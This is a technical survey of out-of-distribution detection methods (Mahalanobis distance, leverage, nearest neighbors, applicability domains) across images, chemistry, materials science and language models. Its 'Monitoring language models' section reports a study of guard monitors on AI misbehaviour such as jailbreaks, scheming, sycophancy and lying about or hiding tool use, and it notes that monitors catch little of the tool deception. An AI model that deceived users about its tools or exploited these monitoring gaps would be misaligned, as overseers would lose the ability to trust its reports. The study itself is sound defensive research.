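The nearest-neighbor detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores an input by its distance to its k-th nearest reference example, so it doesn't need labels or a covariance matrix. The paper argues that this works even when the features don't form normally distributed clusters, and that it avoids the numerical instability of inverting a covariance matrix. With k = 1, P scores 3.0, S 2.2, Q 1.4 and R 1.1, while the reference cities are between 1.4 and 2.2 from their own nearest neighbors, so only P stands out clearly. Like King and Zeng's Gower check, this score ignores correlations between features.

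A related score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of examples around the input with the density around its neighbors, so the same distance raises the score more near a tight cluster than near a loose one. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, found that the local outlier factor outperformed Mahalanobis distance in many tests on image classifiers.

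### ViM and directions absent from the data

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the energy score with the length of the part of x that lies outside the main subspace of the training features. Principal component analysis supplies the subspace. If r is the length of the remainder, ViM treats αr as the logit of an extra label meaning "none of the above" and computes the softmax probability of that label. This ranks inputs in the same order as

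αr + E

The constant α makes the average extra logit equal to the average largest real logit on the training data, so that neither term dominates. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) classifies ViM as a hybrid because it uses both features and logits.

If the main subspace is the diagonal band, ViM scores V at 28 and P at 27, while no reference city scores above 4. It also detects U, whose third feature is zero for every reference entity. It still does not detect Q, which has no remainder and very low energy. The remainder alone is a classical diagnostic for principal components, and ViM adds the logits to it.

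| Score | Distance from the center | Distance from neighbors | Directions absent from the data | Doubt between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage, global Mahalanobis | Yes | No | Only with a ridge penalty | No |
| MSP | No | No | No | Yes |
| Energy | No, and it can fall with distance | No | No | Partly |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | Yes, from the nearest class center | No | Only with a ridge penalty | Indirectly |
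| Relative Mahalanobis | Only in directions that separate classes | No | No | Indirectly |
| Nearest neighbors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ViM | No | No | Yes | Partly |

"Indirectly" means that an input between two classes is far from both class centers. The entries for MSP and energy assume that the classifier gives no weight to features that were always zero in training, as ridge regression would.

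### Results on images

Most comparisons report a detector's miss rate (usually called FPR@95), which is the share of OOD inputs it lets through when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reported an average miss rate of 29% for nearest neighbors and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images in three of the five test sets, but in the other two it missed 68% and 84%, compared with 19% and 48% for nearest neighbors.

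Müller and Hein found one reason for such erratic results. They compared two accurate ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Class-wise Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of the photographs with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with a vision transformer that was slightly less accurate at classification.

The difference was related to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Images with long vectors received high scores and those with short vectors received low scores, whether or not the images were familiar. This explains why the distance often fails to flag a plain black image, whose weak activations produce a short vector.

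Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This made the spreads of SwinV2-B's classes more similar, but changed little for the vision transformer, whose classes already had similar spreads. Mahalanobis++ improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. With one of them, a large ConvNeXtV2, the miss rate on NINCO fell to 18.4%, a record low at the time.

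The drawback of normalization is that it discards length. In the six-point example, Q, at (4, 4), and the reference city at (3, 3) have the same direction, so they become the same point. Normalization is sensible if length mostly reflects something irrelevant, such as contrast in an image, but that may not hold for a language model's representations of cities.

Relative Mahalanobis distance also does well on large image sets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) tested it on many publicly available networks and found that it improved on the class-wise distance in most settings, especially for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better for detection, even when accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

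The hardest of these image tests comes from ImageNet's labeling mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched its validation set for images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as an aquarium fish called a Denison barb that was labeled "electric ray". They checked each image by hand and kept 655. Other test sets come from separate collections, so a detector may partly respond to differences in how people gathered the photographs. These images went through the same process as the ordinary ones, and they had already misled human annotators.

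Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Two versions of Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++ and its relative variant, took first place on six of the eight. But the lead over the runner-up was only 2.1 points for one classifier and 2.8 for another, and at a false alarm rate of 5%, even the best pairing of detector and classifier missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar images.

A different set of detectors did best on *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images made for OOD research. The top three on average were ViM, GRAM and ATS. Newer and larger networks did not always detect unfamiliar images better, and some of the improvement they did show came from pretraining data that overlapped with the supposedly unfamiliar images.

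Large pretrained networks may nevertheless reduce the need for complex detectors. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared global Mahalanobis distance, which uses no labels, with a more complex detector based on local structure. Their performance converged as the pretrained models grew. The overlap that *ICONIC-444* describes could also contribute to this result, since a network may represent images well because it has already seen similar ones.

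### The choice of layer

To detect unfamiliar inputs, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, applied each network's final classification step to its earlier layers and computed softmax confidence at every layer. A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last, but averaging the scores of three to six layers, including the last, sometimes improved detection a lot.

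The benefit was largest for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The average miss rate on four test sets fell from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP and from 42.3% to 30.7% for another, although the second version's miss rate rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of the sets. Networks trained to classify images gained little, probably because their successive layers contain much the same information. Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers without OOD data, by looking for combinations in which the scores of ordinary images were tightly concentrated. They tested confidence scores, and the best layers for a distance could be different.

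Ray joined the features of an early and a late layer before computing Mahalanobis distance, and reported an average AUROC of 0.948 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. An extra training objective that pulled each class tightly around its center improved the classifier's accuracy but lowered the AUROC to 0.937. This is weak evidence, because the final score also used a calibration step trained on images from one of the three test sources.

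The choice of layer is mostly fixed for a relation map, because the map takes x from one particular layer and its data support is defined there. A score from another layer could still show that an entity is unfamiliar, but it would not describe the region in which the map was fitted.

### Brain recordings and robots

Bomatter and Gouk tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. They trained a network on data from more than 2,300 people to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings. They altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic and checked whether each detector could separate the altered recordings from the originals. The table gives the AUROC for the strongest version of each disturbance, except for the electrical reference, where it gives the AUROC for one of three versions.

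| Disturbance | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Channels in the wrong order | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Different electrical reference | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Low frequencies removed | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| High frequencies removed | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Class-wise Mahalanobis distance did better than the confidence-based scores on the first three disturbances, but worse than chance when low frequencies were missing. On a second data set, its AUROC for that disturbance was 0.15, so altered recordings usually looked more ordinary than unaltered ones. A likely reason is that removing part of the signal weakens the network's activations and moves the features toward the center, much as a black image does. Bomatter and Gouk did not normalize the features, so their study doesn't show whether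 Mahalanobis++ would have helped.

SITN, which clearly performed best, trains a separate generative network on the raw data instead of using the classifier. The network learns to turn random noise into realistic recordings. To test a new recording, SITN runs this process backward and checks whether the result looks like random noise.

MSP was useful instead for identifying likely errors on unaltered recordings. Withholding the least confident 12% of predictions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, whereas SITN's scores had little connection with accuracy for most of these recordings. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar recording, which supports Li and colleagues' argument that such scores measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar.

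In robotics, the aim is usually to predict failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of robot movements. Its distance score uses a separate mean and covariance for each position in the sequence, adds a small ridge penalty, and takes the largest squared Mahalanobis distance. A second score compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. Large differences suggest that the robot has no consistent plan.

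The two scores detected different failures. Seligmann and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For one of the two networks, on a task with blocks, the distance reached 0.73 and the consistency score 0.95. For the other network, on a task with a drawer, the distance reached 0.90 and the consistency score 0.83. An alarm that went off when either score was high reached 0.81 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, so it was not always the best option, but it did better than the weaker score in both cases.

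Mahalanobis distance can look perfect on a small sample. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, a study of robots that read industrial gauges, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used it to flag videos spoiled by glare, shadow or blur. It flagged all 53 such videos at every threshold, about six seconds before a human observer did, in videos about ten seconds long. Ho and colleagues still warn that Mahalanobis distance overfits the calibration data, and they prefer a score based on how well their model predicts the next frame.

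Their figures give another reason for doubt. With thresholds at the 90%, 95% and 100% quantiles, the reported accuracy of Mahalanobis distance on ordinary videos was exactly 90%, 95% and 100%. The test sets contained 45 successes and 37 known failures. Neither 90% of 45 nor 90% of 37 is a whole number, so these figures may describe the calibration videos instead. With so few videos and so many features, a distance could easily flag every new video, familiar or not, for the same reason that reference entities have much lower leverage than ordinary new ones.

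### Monitoring language models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify conversations with an AI system as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether OOD detectors can help guard models catch kinds of misbehavior missing from their training data. The training data of commercial guard models covers most known kinds, so Feng and colleagues trained their own models on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds they had left out.

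They added two OOD scores. Perplexity is high when a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations gives low probability to the words that actually occur. The other score was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activations from those of safe training conversations, with a single mean and covariance. The combined monitor used

S = S_guard + λS_OOD

with the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor flagged, when its threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. The guard model was a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.

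| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
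| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Using both scores raised average recall by seven percentage points, and Mahalanobis distance alone accounted for six of them. This is a sizable gain for an addition that takes little computation. In another family of models, the best combination of OOD detection and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without OOD detection. An ensemble of five guard models did not help, because their outputs were too similar.

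No method that Feng and colleagues tried reached 20% on the two kinds of deception about tools or on insecure code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long exchange hardly change it. Mahalanobis distance depends on what the guard model represents. The activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative improvements for conversations well off that line, but even these were small in absolute terms. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may merge inputs that its training did not require it to distinguish, as in Li and colleagues' classifier, which confused dogs with cats.

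Harmless conversations can also be unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the share flagged to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged.

Leverage helps to explain why twenty examples were enough. A point that coincides with 20 reference points can't have a leverage above 1/20 (0.05), however remote it was before they were added. The guard model has 3,584 features and its training set contained 85,164 conversations, only some of them safe, so the average leverage was at least 0.042. Twenty examples can therefore reduce the leverage of whatever Swahili conversations have in common to about that of an ordinary conversation.

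Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to the internal activations of six language models, using about 206,000 safe examples each and no unsafe ones. They then tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. On the five larger models, global Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.903 for a mixture of several normal distributions.

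Chen and colleagues' own methods reached 0.904 and 0.909. Both start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with thousands of features, only about a hundred of which are active at a time. They then group the safe examples into clusters and use only a few of the features. The simpler method measures an activation's distance from the nearest cluster's center on the features that are active most often. The other measures the error when a version of the autoencoder adapted to that cluster reconstructs the activation.

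The advantage over Mahalanobis distance was small on average but varied between models. The better of the two methods was ahead by 0.076 on GPT-oss-20B but by only 0.003 on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4. A linear classifier trained on unsafe examples scored 0.972 to 0.993 on the five larger models, so using labels improved detection far more than using a better distance did.

These tests were also favorable, because the safe test examples resembled the safe training examples. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, the simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. It was below chance in three of the six models, so the method often rated unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. The AUROC recovered to at least 0.962 after they adjusted each cluster's scores using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless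 data. Like the Swahili test, this result shows that a detector of unfamiliar text needs some labeled examples before it can work as a detector of unsafe text.

### Leverage and the hull under other names

Published comparisons of OOD detectors do not seem to include leverage by name. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* computes leverage from last-layer features, but uses it for prediction intervals rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs.

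Several of the comparisons nevertheless effectively test leverage, because a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance ranks inputs in the same order. Chen and colleagues' baseline, Feng and colleagues' detector and the label-free score in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* are all distances of this kind. Seligmann and colleagues' score is the largest of several ridge leverages. Because Chen and colleagues' baseline ranks inputs as leverage does, replacing leverage with the best unsupervised method in their tests would have raised the average AUROC by only 0.016.

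These comparisons also seem to omit convex hull membership, presumably because nearly every input would fall outside the hull. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) tests the closest substitute on a standard image benchmark. It scores inputs by comparing their features with bounding boxes and reports competitive results. A single box around the six reference cities would contain P, so this kind of check can miss hidden extrapolation.

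A graded version of the hull check has done well on text. John Tukey's halfspace depth is the smallest share of reference points that lie at or beyond the new point in any direction. A depth of zero means that the point is outside the hull. R has depth zero because no reference points lie at or beyond it in the direction 2x₁ − x₂. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) average over random directions instead of using the worst one. In each direction, they take the share of reference points on either side of the new point and keep the smaller share. R then gets a depth above zero, because it has reference points on both sides in most directions.

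Colombo and colleagues averaged each text's representations over all layers, then computed this depth within the predicted class. Across eight data sets and three kinds of language model, its AUROC was about three points higher than that of earlier methods. Averaging the layers may account for part of the gain, but they report that the depth also did better than Mahalanobis distance when each was used after the averaging step.

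## Does distance from the training data predict larger errors?

On average, it does. In chemistry and materials science, where researchers can check predictions against measurements or precise calculations, models usually make larger errors on inputs far from their training data. But the difference is often modest, so distance is a poor guide to whether any single prediction is wrong.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

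Chemists use regression to predict a compound's toxicity or other activity from descriptors, numbers such as its weight or its count of a certain chemical group. They call such a model a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR). Its predictions can replace some animal tests, so regulators need to know its applicability domain, the range of compounds it works for. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) therefore made a defined applicability domain the third of its principles for validating QSARs, according to *On a simple approach for determining applicability domain of QSAR models*.

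*In Silico Studies on Triterpenoid Saponins Permeation through the Blood–Brain Barrier* defines the applicability domain as the range of structures and responses in which a model predicts with a given reliability. This definition concerns prediction errors, but most checks for the domain measure only distance from the training data. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain at all for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covers, about 37%.

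A common check uses leverage. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* places a compound outside the domain if its leverage exceeds 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors and n is the number of training compounds. Minitab's 3p/n rule is the same, because its p also counts the constant term. With two normally distributed descriptors and a large training set, the rule flags about 1.8% of ordinary compounds. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones* uses 2.5 instead of 3, which would raise the figure to 3.9%.

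Chemists usually display leverage in a Williams plot, which plots each compound's standardized residual against its leverage and marks the leverage limit with a vertical line. In a plot of Hoaglin and Welsch's wooden beams, beam 4 would have high leverage but a small residual, while beam 1 would have lower leverage but a large residual. An untested compound has no residual, so the plot can show only its leverage.

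The plot doesn't test whether prediction errors grow with leverage, even for training compounds. A training compound with high leverage pulls the fitted surface toward itself, so its residual variance, σ²(1 − h), shrinks as leverage rises. Standardizing the residuals removes this effect. For a new compound, the noise in its own measurement adds to the variance of the prediction, so the error has variance σ²(1 + h).

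If the linear model is correct, this formula implies a weak link between leverage and error. Suppose a model has 100 training compounds and five coefficients. The average leverage is 0.05 and the 3p/n limit is 0.15. The typical error at the limit is then √(1.15/1.05) times the error at average leverage, or about 5% larger. The limit is useful mainly because the linear relation may not hold beyond the training data, and only measured errors can show how often it fails.

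### Accuracy and coverage

*Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) presents a software library for chemists with eleven applicability domain checks, including leverage, Hotelling's T², bounding boxes, the convex hull and nearest neighbors. Leverage and T² differ only in their cutoffs, but other checks can give completely different results. In the six-point example, the bounding box excludes only Q, the 3p/n leverage rule excludes only P, and the hull excludes P, Q and R.

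*Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, combines the bounding box with the 3p/n rule. This pairing is sensible because the two checks together would exclude both P and Q.

No method has become standard. In 2013, Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues wrote in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* that nobody had yet identified an optimal method, and the review of thyroid models reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The most direct comparison of convex hulls and distance so far is Bonnasse-Gahot's test on image classifiers, in which distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership did.

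*QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* evaluates leverage and several other checks by how much removing predictions outside the domain improves performance, and by coverage, the share of chemicals that remain. Either measure alone can be misleading, because a very strict check may improve accuracy by rejecting nearly every chemical.

Even a check that correctly identifies error-prone compounds can reduce the overall error rate only slightly. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 compounds wrong, and a check excludes 100 compounds, of which 20 are wrong. The excluded compounds have an error rate of 20%, twice the average, but removing them lowers the overall rate only from 10% to 8.9%. The check also discards 80 correct predictions and misses 80 of the 100 errors.

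### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar molecules

Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, measured the link between distance and error for neural networks that predict eleven kinds of toxicity. They grouped similar molecules into clusters and put each cluster entirely in the training, validation or test data, so that the networks could not do well just by recognizing close relatives. They divided the test molecules into quarters by Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training molecule. Tanimoto similarity is the number of small chemical fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in either.

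| Average over eleven kinds of toxicity | Least familiar quarter | Most familiar quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The AUROC here measures how well the model predicts toxicity, not how well it detects unfamiliar molecules. The model ranked a toxic molecule below a harmless one 23% of the time in the least familiar quarter of molecules and 14% of the time in the most familiar. The Matthews correlation coefficient compares yes-or-no predictions with the truth, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. All three measures improved with familiarity, but the model was still much better than chance on the least familiar molecules.

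The trend varied greatly between kinds of toxicity. For binding to part of the estrogen receptor, the AUROC rose from 0.71 in the least familiar quarter to 0.81, 0.95 and 0.96 in the successively more familiar ones. For the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria, it changed only modestly. For several other kinds it did not rise steadily, which Strømme and colleagues attribute to small numbers of toxic molecules in some quarters. The estrogen result is also imprecise. Even over the whole test set, the 95% confidence interval for a single network's AUROC on that task ran from 0.80 to 0.94. Strømme and colleagues caution against using similarity as a rule for judging individual molecules.

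Chemical similarity may not be the best distance to use. In *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures*, Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026) compared several distances for networks that predict properties such as energy and polarizability. The seven prediction tasks covered small organic molecules and metal complexes. For each distance, they ranked the test molecules by how close they were to the nearest training molecule, then measured the error over a growing share of the test set, starting with the closest. If a distance is useful, the error starts low and rises as more remote molecules are added.

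Distance between the network's learned representations, in its latent space, was the most useful. Among the distances that don't depend on the network, one based on the three-dimensional positions of atoms reduced error the most on five of the seven tasks.

That distance was much better at finding molecules with similar properties than at finding predictions with large errors. Averaging the atomization energies of a molecule's five nearest neighbors ranked the organic molecules by atomization energy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. But Toney and colleagues describe the distance as less useful for ranking errors, probably because a network can learn a smooth trend and apply it correctly even to molecules without close neighbors.

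The result for latent distance supports measuring leverage or distance in the same representation that a relation map uses. However, the test molecules came from the same collections as the training molecules. Distance in a representation may rank errors well for such molecules and still fail to distinguish an entirely new kind of input from the training data, as when Li and colleagues' classifier represented dogs much like cats.

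### The extrapolation grade in materials science

An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. It replaces slow quantum-mechanical calculations in simulations. During a simulation, the atoms may move into arrangements unlike any in the training data. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes an extrapolation grade that Evgeny Podryabinkin and Alexander Shapeev developed to detect such arrangements.

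The calculation begins by selecting p of the n training rows, where p is again the number of coefficients. These rows form a square matrix A, and the aim is to make the absolute value of its determinant as large as possible. Statisticians call this criterion D-optimality. An algorithm called MaxVol searches for such a set by exchanging one row at a time. The next step is to write the new point's row as a weighted sum of the selected rows:

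x' = c'A, so c' = x'A⁻¹

The grade γ is the largest absolute value among these weights. Grasselli and colleagues instead use the length of c, which is the square root of a leverage computed from the selected rows alone.

The way the rows were selected limits every training point's weights to at most 1 in absolute value. Replacing row j of A with the new point multiplies the determinant by cⱼ, so swapping in a training point with a larger weight would have increased the determinant's magnitude. The same limit applies to every point in the convex hull, because its weights are averages of the training points' weights. A point with a grade above 1 is therefore outside the hull. Podryabinkin and Shapeev treat grades up to 1 as within the distribution and grades far above 1 as strongly outside it.

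In the six-point example, MaxVol could select (−3, −3), (1, 2) and (2, 1), which gives grades of 2.33 for P, 0.89 for R, 0.78 for Q and 0.33 for S. But (3, 3), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) give a determinant of the same size, and with those rows Q's grade is 1.22. Whether Q passes therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of rows, while P's grade is 2.33 either way. This is a good reason not to give much weight to grades close to 1.

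Materials scientists use the grade for active learning, in which they choose new training examples while the model is in use. When a simulation reaches an arrangement with a high grade, they can run the quantum-mechanical calculation for it and add the result to the training data. A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary calculation. Under a linear model with normal noise, the information gained from a new example is ½ log(1 + h), where h is its leverage. Measuring the answer at P would therefore give about eleven times as much information as measuring it at S.

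Evidence that the grade predicts errors is less direct than its wide use suggests. Grasselli and colleagues report that the grade correlates fully with the largest disagreement within an ensemble of models. But they cite work in which ensembles of neural networks underestimated their own uncertainty, so a grade that matches ensemble disagreement may not match the true errors. Other studies they review compared distance with error. In one, potentials had larger errors where the training data were sparse in representation space. In another, greater dissimilarity from the training data went with larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. Grasselli and colleagues conclude that the exact correlation depends on the material and the model.

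Errors depend on the direction of extrapolation as well as the distance. Potentials trained at high temperatures tend to work well at lower ones, presumably because hot atoms also pass through many of the arrangements found in a cooler material. Prediction is generally feasible for new mixtures of elements in the training data, but much harder for elements absent from it.

In *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry*, Chong, Bigi and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from an experiment that changed the training data. They trained a linear potential on 800 dense carbon structures without surfaces and tested it on structures with surfaces. From a pool of other structures without surfaces, they selected the one that most increased the prediction rigidity of the test structures, which amounts to lowering their leverage. Adding it to the training data reduced the root-mean-square error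 on the surfaces by 0.297 electronvolts. Random choices increased the rigidity much less. Leverage thus helped to identify useful data even among structures without surfaces.

### Lakes and maps

Ecologists often predict conditions where nobody has taken measurements. Bartley and colleagues fitted a joint model of nitrogen, phosphorus, chlorophyll and water clarity to data on 8,910 lakes in the northeastern and midwestern United States. Many lakes lacked some or all of the four measurements. A covariance matrix V describes the uncertainty of each lake's four predictions. Bartley and colleagues reduced V to a single number using either its trace, the sum of the four variances, or its determinant, which also takes account of the correlations.

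If every lake in the fit had all four measurements and the prior had little influence, V would be the lake's leverage h times the noise covariance Σ. Its trace would be h times the trace of Σ, and its determinant h⁴ times the determinant of Σ, so both would rank lakes in the same order as leverage. Missing measurements break this equivalence because some of the four relations are then fitted to fewer lakes than others.

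The table shows how many lakes exceeded each limit. The last column is for predictions of nitrogen alone in 5,031 lakes, based on any other measurements available for each lake.

| Limit, computed from sampled lakes | Trace | Determinant | Nitrogen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest value without influential lakes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 9 | 8 | 73 |
| 95th percentile | 33 | 37 | 386 |

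The choice of limit matters far more than the choice between trace and determinant. For nitrogen, the 95th percentile limit flagged 7.7% of the unsampled lakes, but 5% of the sampled lakes also exceed it by definition. As a group, the unsampled lakes were therefore only slightly more unusual than the sampled ones.

Like P, most of the flagged lakes had ordinary values for each characteristic but an unusual combination of them. With the determinant and the 95th percentile, for example, lakes with more than 26 kilometers of shoreline at elevations of at least 279 meters were likely to be flagged. Bartley and colleagues suggest that some may be reservoirs. They did not compare the flagged predictions with measured values, so the study does not show whether predictions are worse where the data are thin.

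They also warn against using prediction variance for yes-or-no outcomes. If the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1 far from the data, the variance p(1 − p) approaches zero, so the most remote points can look the safest. They recommend leverage instead because it depends only on the predictors.

In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma introduced the area of applicability for models that produce maps. It covers the points close enough to the training data that Meyer and Pebesma expect the model's average cross-validation error to apply. They measure closeness with a dissimilarity index, which is a new point's distance to its nearest training point divided by the average distance between training points, after rescaling the predictors and weighting them by their importance to the model. To set the limit, they compute the index for each training point using its nearest neighbor in the other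 cross-validation folds, the groups that take turns as test data. The limit is the largest of these values after removing outliers, so it depends on how researchers split the data to measure the model's error.

The size of the area of applicability therefore depends on how the test folds are chosen. Folds made of whole countries would normally give a larger area than random folds, because each place's nearest neighbor in another fold would be farther away. But the expected error within that area would also be higher, since leaving out whole countries more than doubled the average error of Gurnee and Tegmark's probe. Anyone who uses this method for a relation map should report the area and the error together.

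### From average errors to a single prediction

A strong average trend still leaves much uncertainty about individual predictions. Suppose that errors are normally distributed around zero and that their standard deviation is twice as large far from the data as near it. If we pick one distant and one nearby prediction at random, the probability that the distant one has the larger error is

(2/π) arctan(2) = 0.70

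For this probability to reach 0.90, the standard deviation would have to be more than six times as large far from the data.

Chong and colleagues estimated error variance from last-layer leverage for three neural network potentials, then averaged the squared errors of 25 or 50 test structures with similar estimates. The averaged squared error rose in proportion to the estimated variance. Averaging makes this trend visible because the variance describes the spread of possible errors, and a single structure with a high estimate may still have an error close to zero.

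Most of the large errors may also occur near the data, because most predictions are made there. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 predictions are near the data and 100 are far from it, and that the distant errors again have twice the standard deviation of the nearby ones. If an error is serious when it exceeds two of the nearby standard deviations, we would expect about 41 serious errors near the data and 32 far from it. Flagging every distant prediction would therefore miss more than half of the serious errors, and 68 of the 100 flags would be false alarms. Activity cliffs, in which two similar molecules have very different activities, would add more errors near the data.

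When measured errors are available, it makes sense to use them directly. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* recommends collecting new data for the groups of compounds with the highest error rates. For a relation map, one could hold out whole countries, group their cities by leverage and report the share of wrong answers in each group. A new city's leverage would then give an estimated error rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict, if the city resembles the ones held out.

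## Do the diagnostics flag unfamiliar entities in language models?

Chemists can compare a distance score with measured errors, and researchers could do the same for relation maps, since the correct answers, such as which country a city is in, are easy to look up. But the main studies of these maps don't compute leverage, Mahalanobis distance or hull membership. They show that a map can fail for entities the language model has learned well, and that a model can represent a name as unfamiliar in a way that a distance score could easily miss.

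### Reading a map off the model

Given a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", a language model turns the representation x of the name into a final vector f(x), which determines the next word. The function f is not linear, but near any one entity xᵢ it is close to its tangent, f(xᵢ) + Jᵢ(x − xᵢ), where the Jacobian Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of f at xᵢ. Hernandez and colleagues average the tangents at eight entities, which gives a map Wx + b with

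W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of f(xᵢ) − Jᵢxᵢ

They then multiply W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, because W otherwise underestimates how much the output changes from one entity to another. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the map returns much the same answer for every entity without such a constant.

A regression on eight examples reproduced the model's answers less well. This is unsurprising, because eight examples cover few directions, whereas each Jacobian covers them all.

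Hernandez and colleagues measured a map's faithfulness, the share of new entities for which the map and the full model produce the same first token, counting only facts that the model gets right. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of their 47 relations. Rohweder and colleagues did the same for 28 relations with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and again found that faithfulness differed greatly between relations. The table shows faithfulness for some of these relations, with the average number of entities that share an answer.

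| Relation | Faithfulness | Entities per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete to sport | 0.95 | 63.6 |
| City to country | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| Landmark to country | 0.80 | 9.2 |
| Person to university | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Company to headquarters | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Star to constellation | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Country to currency | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Person to mother | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.05 | 1.0 |

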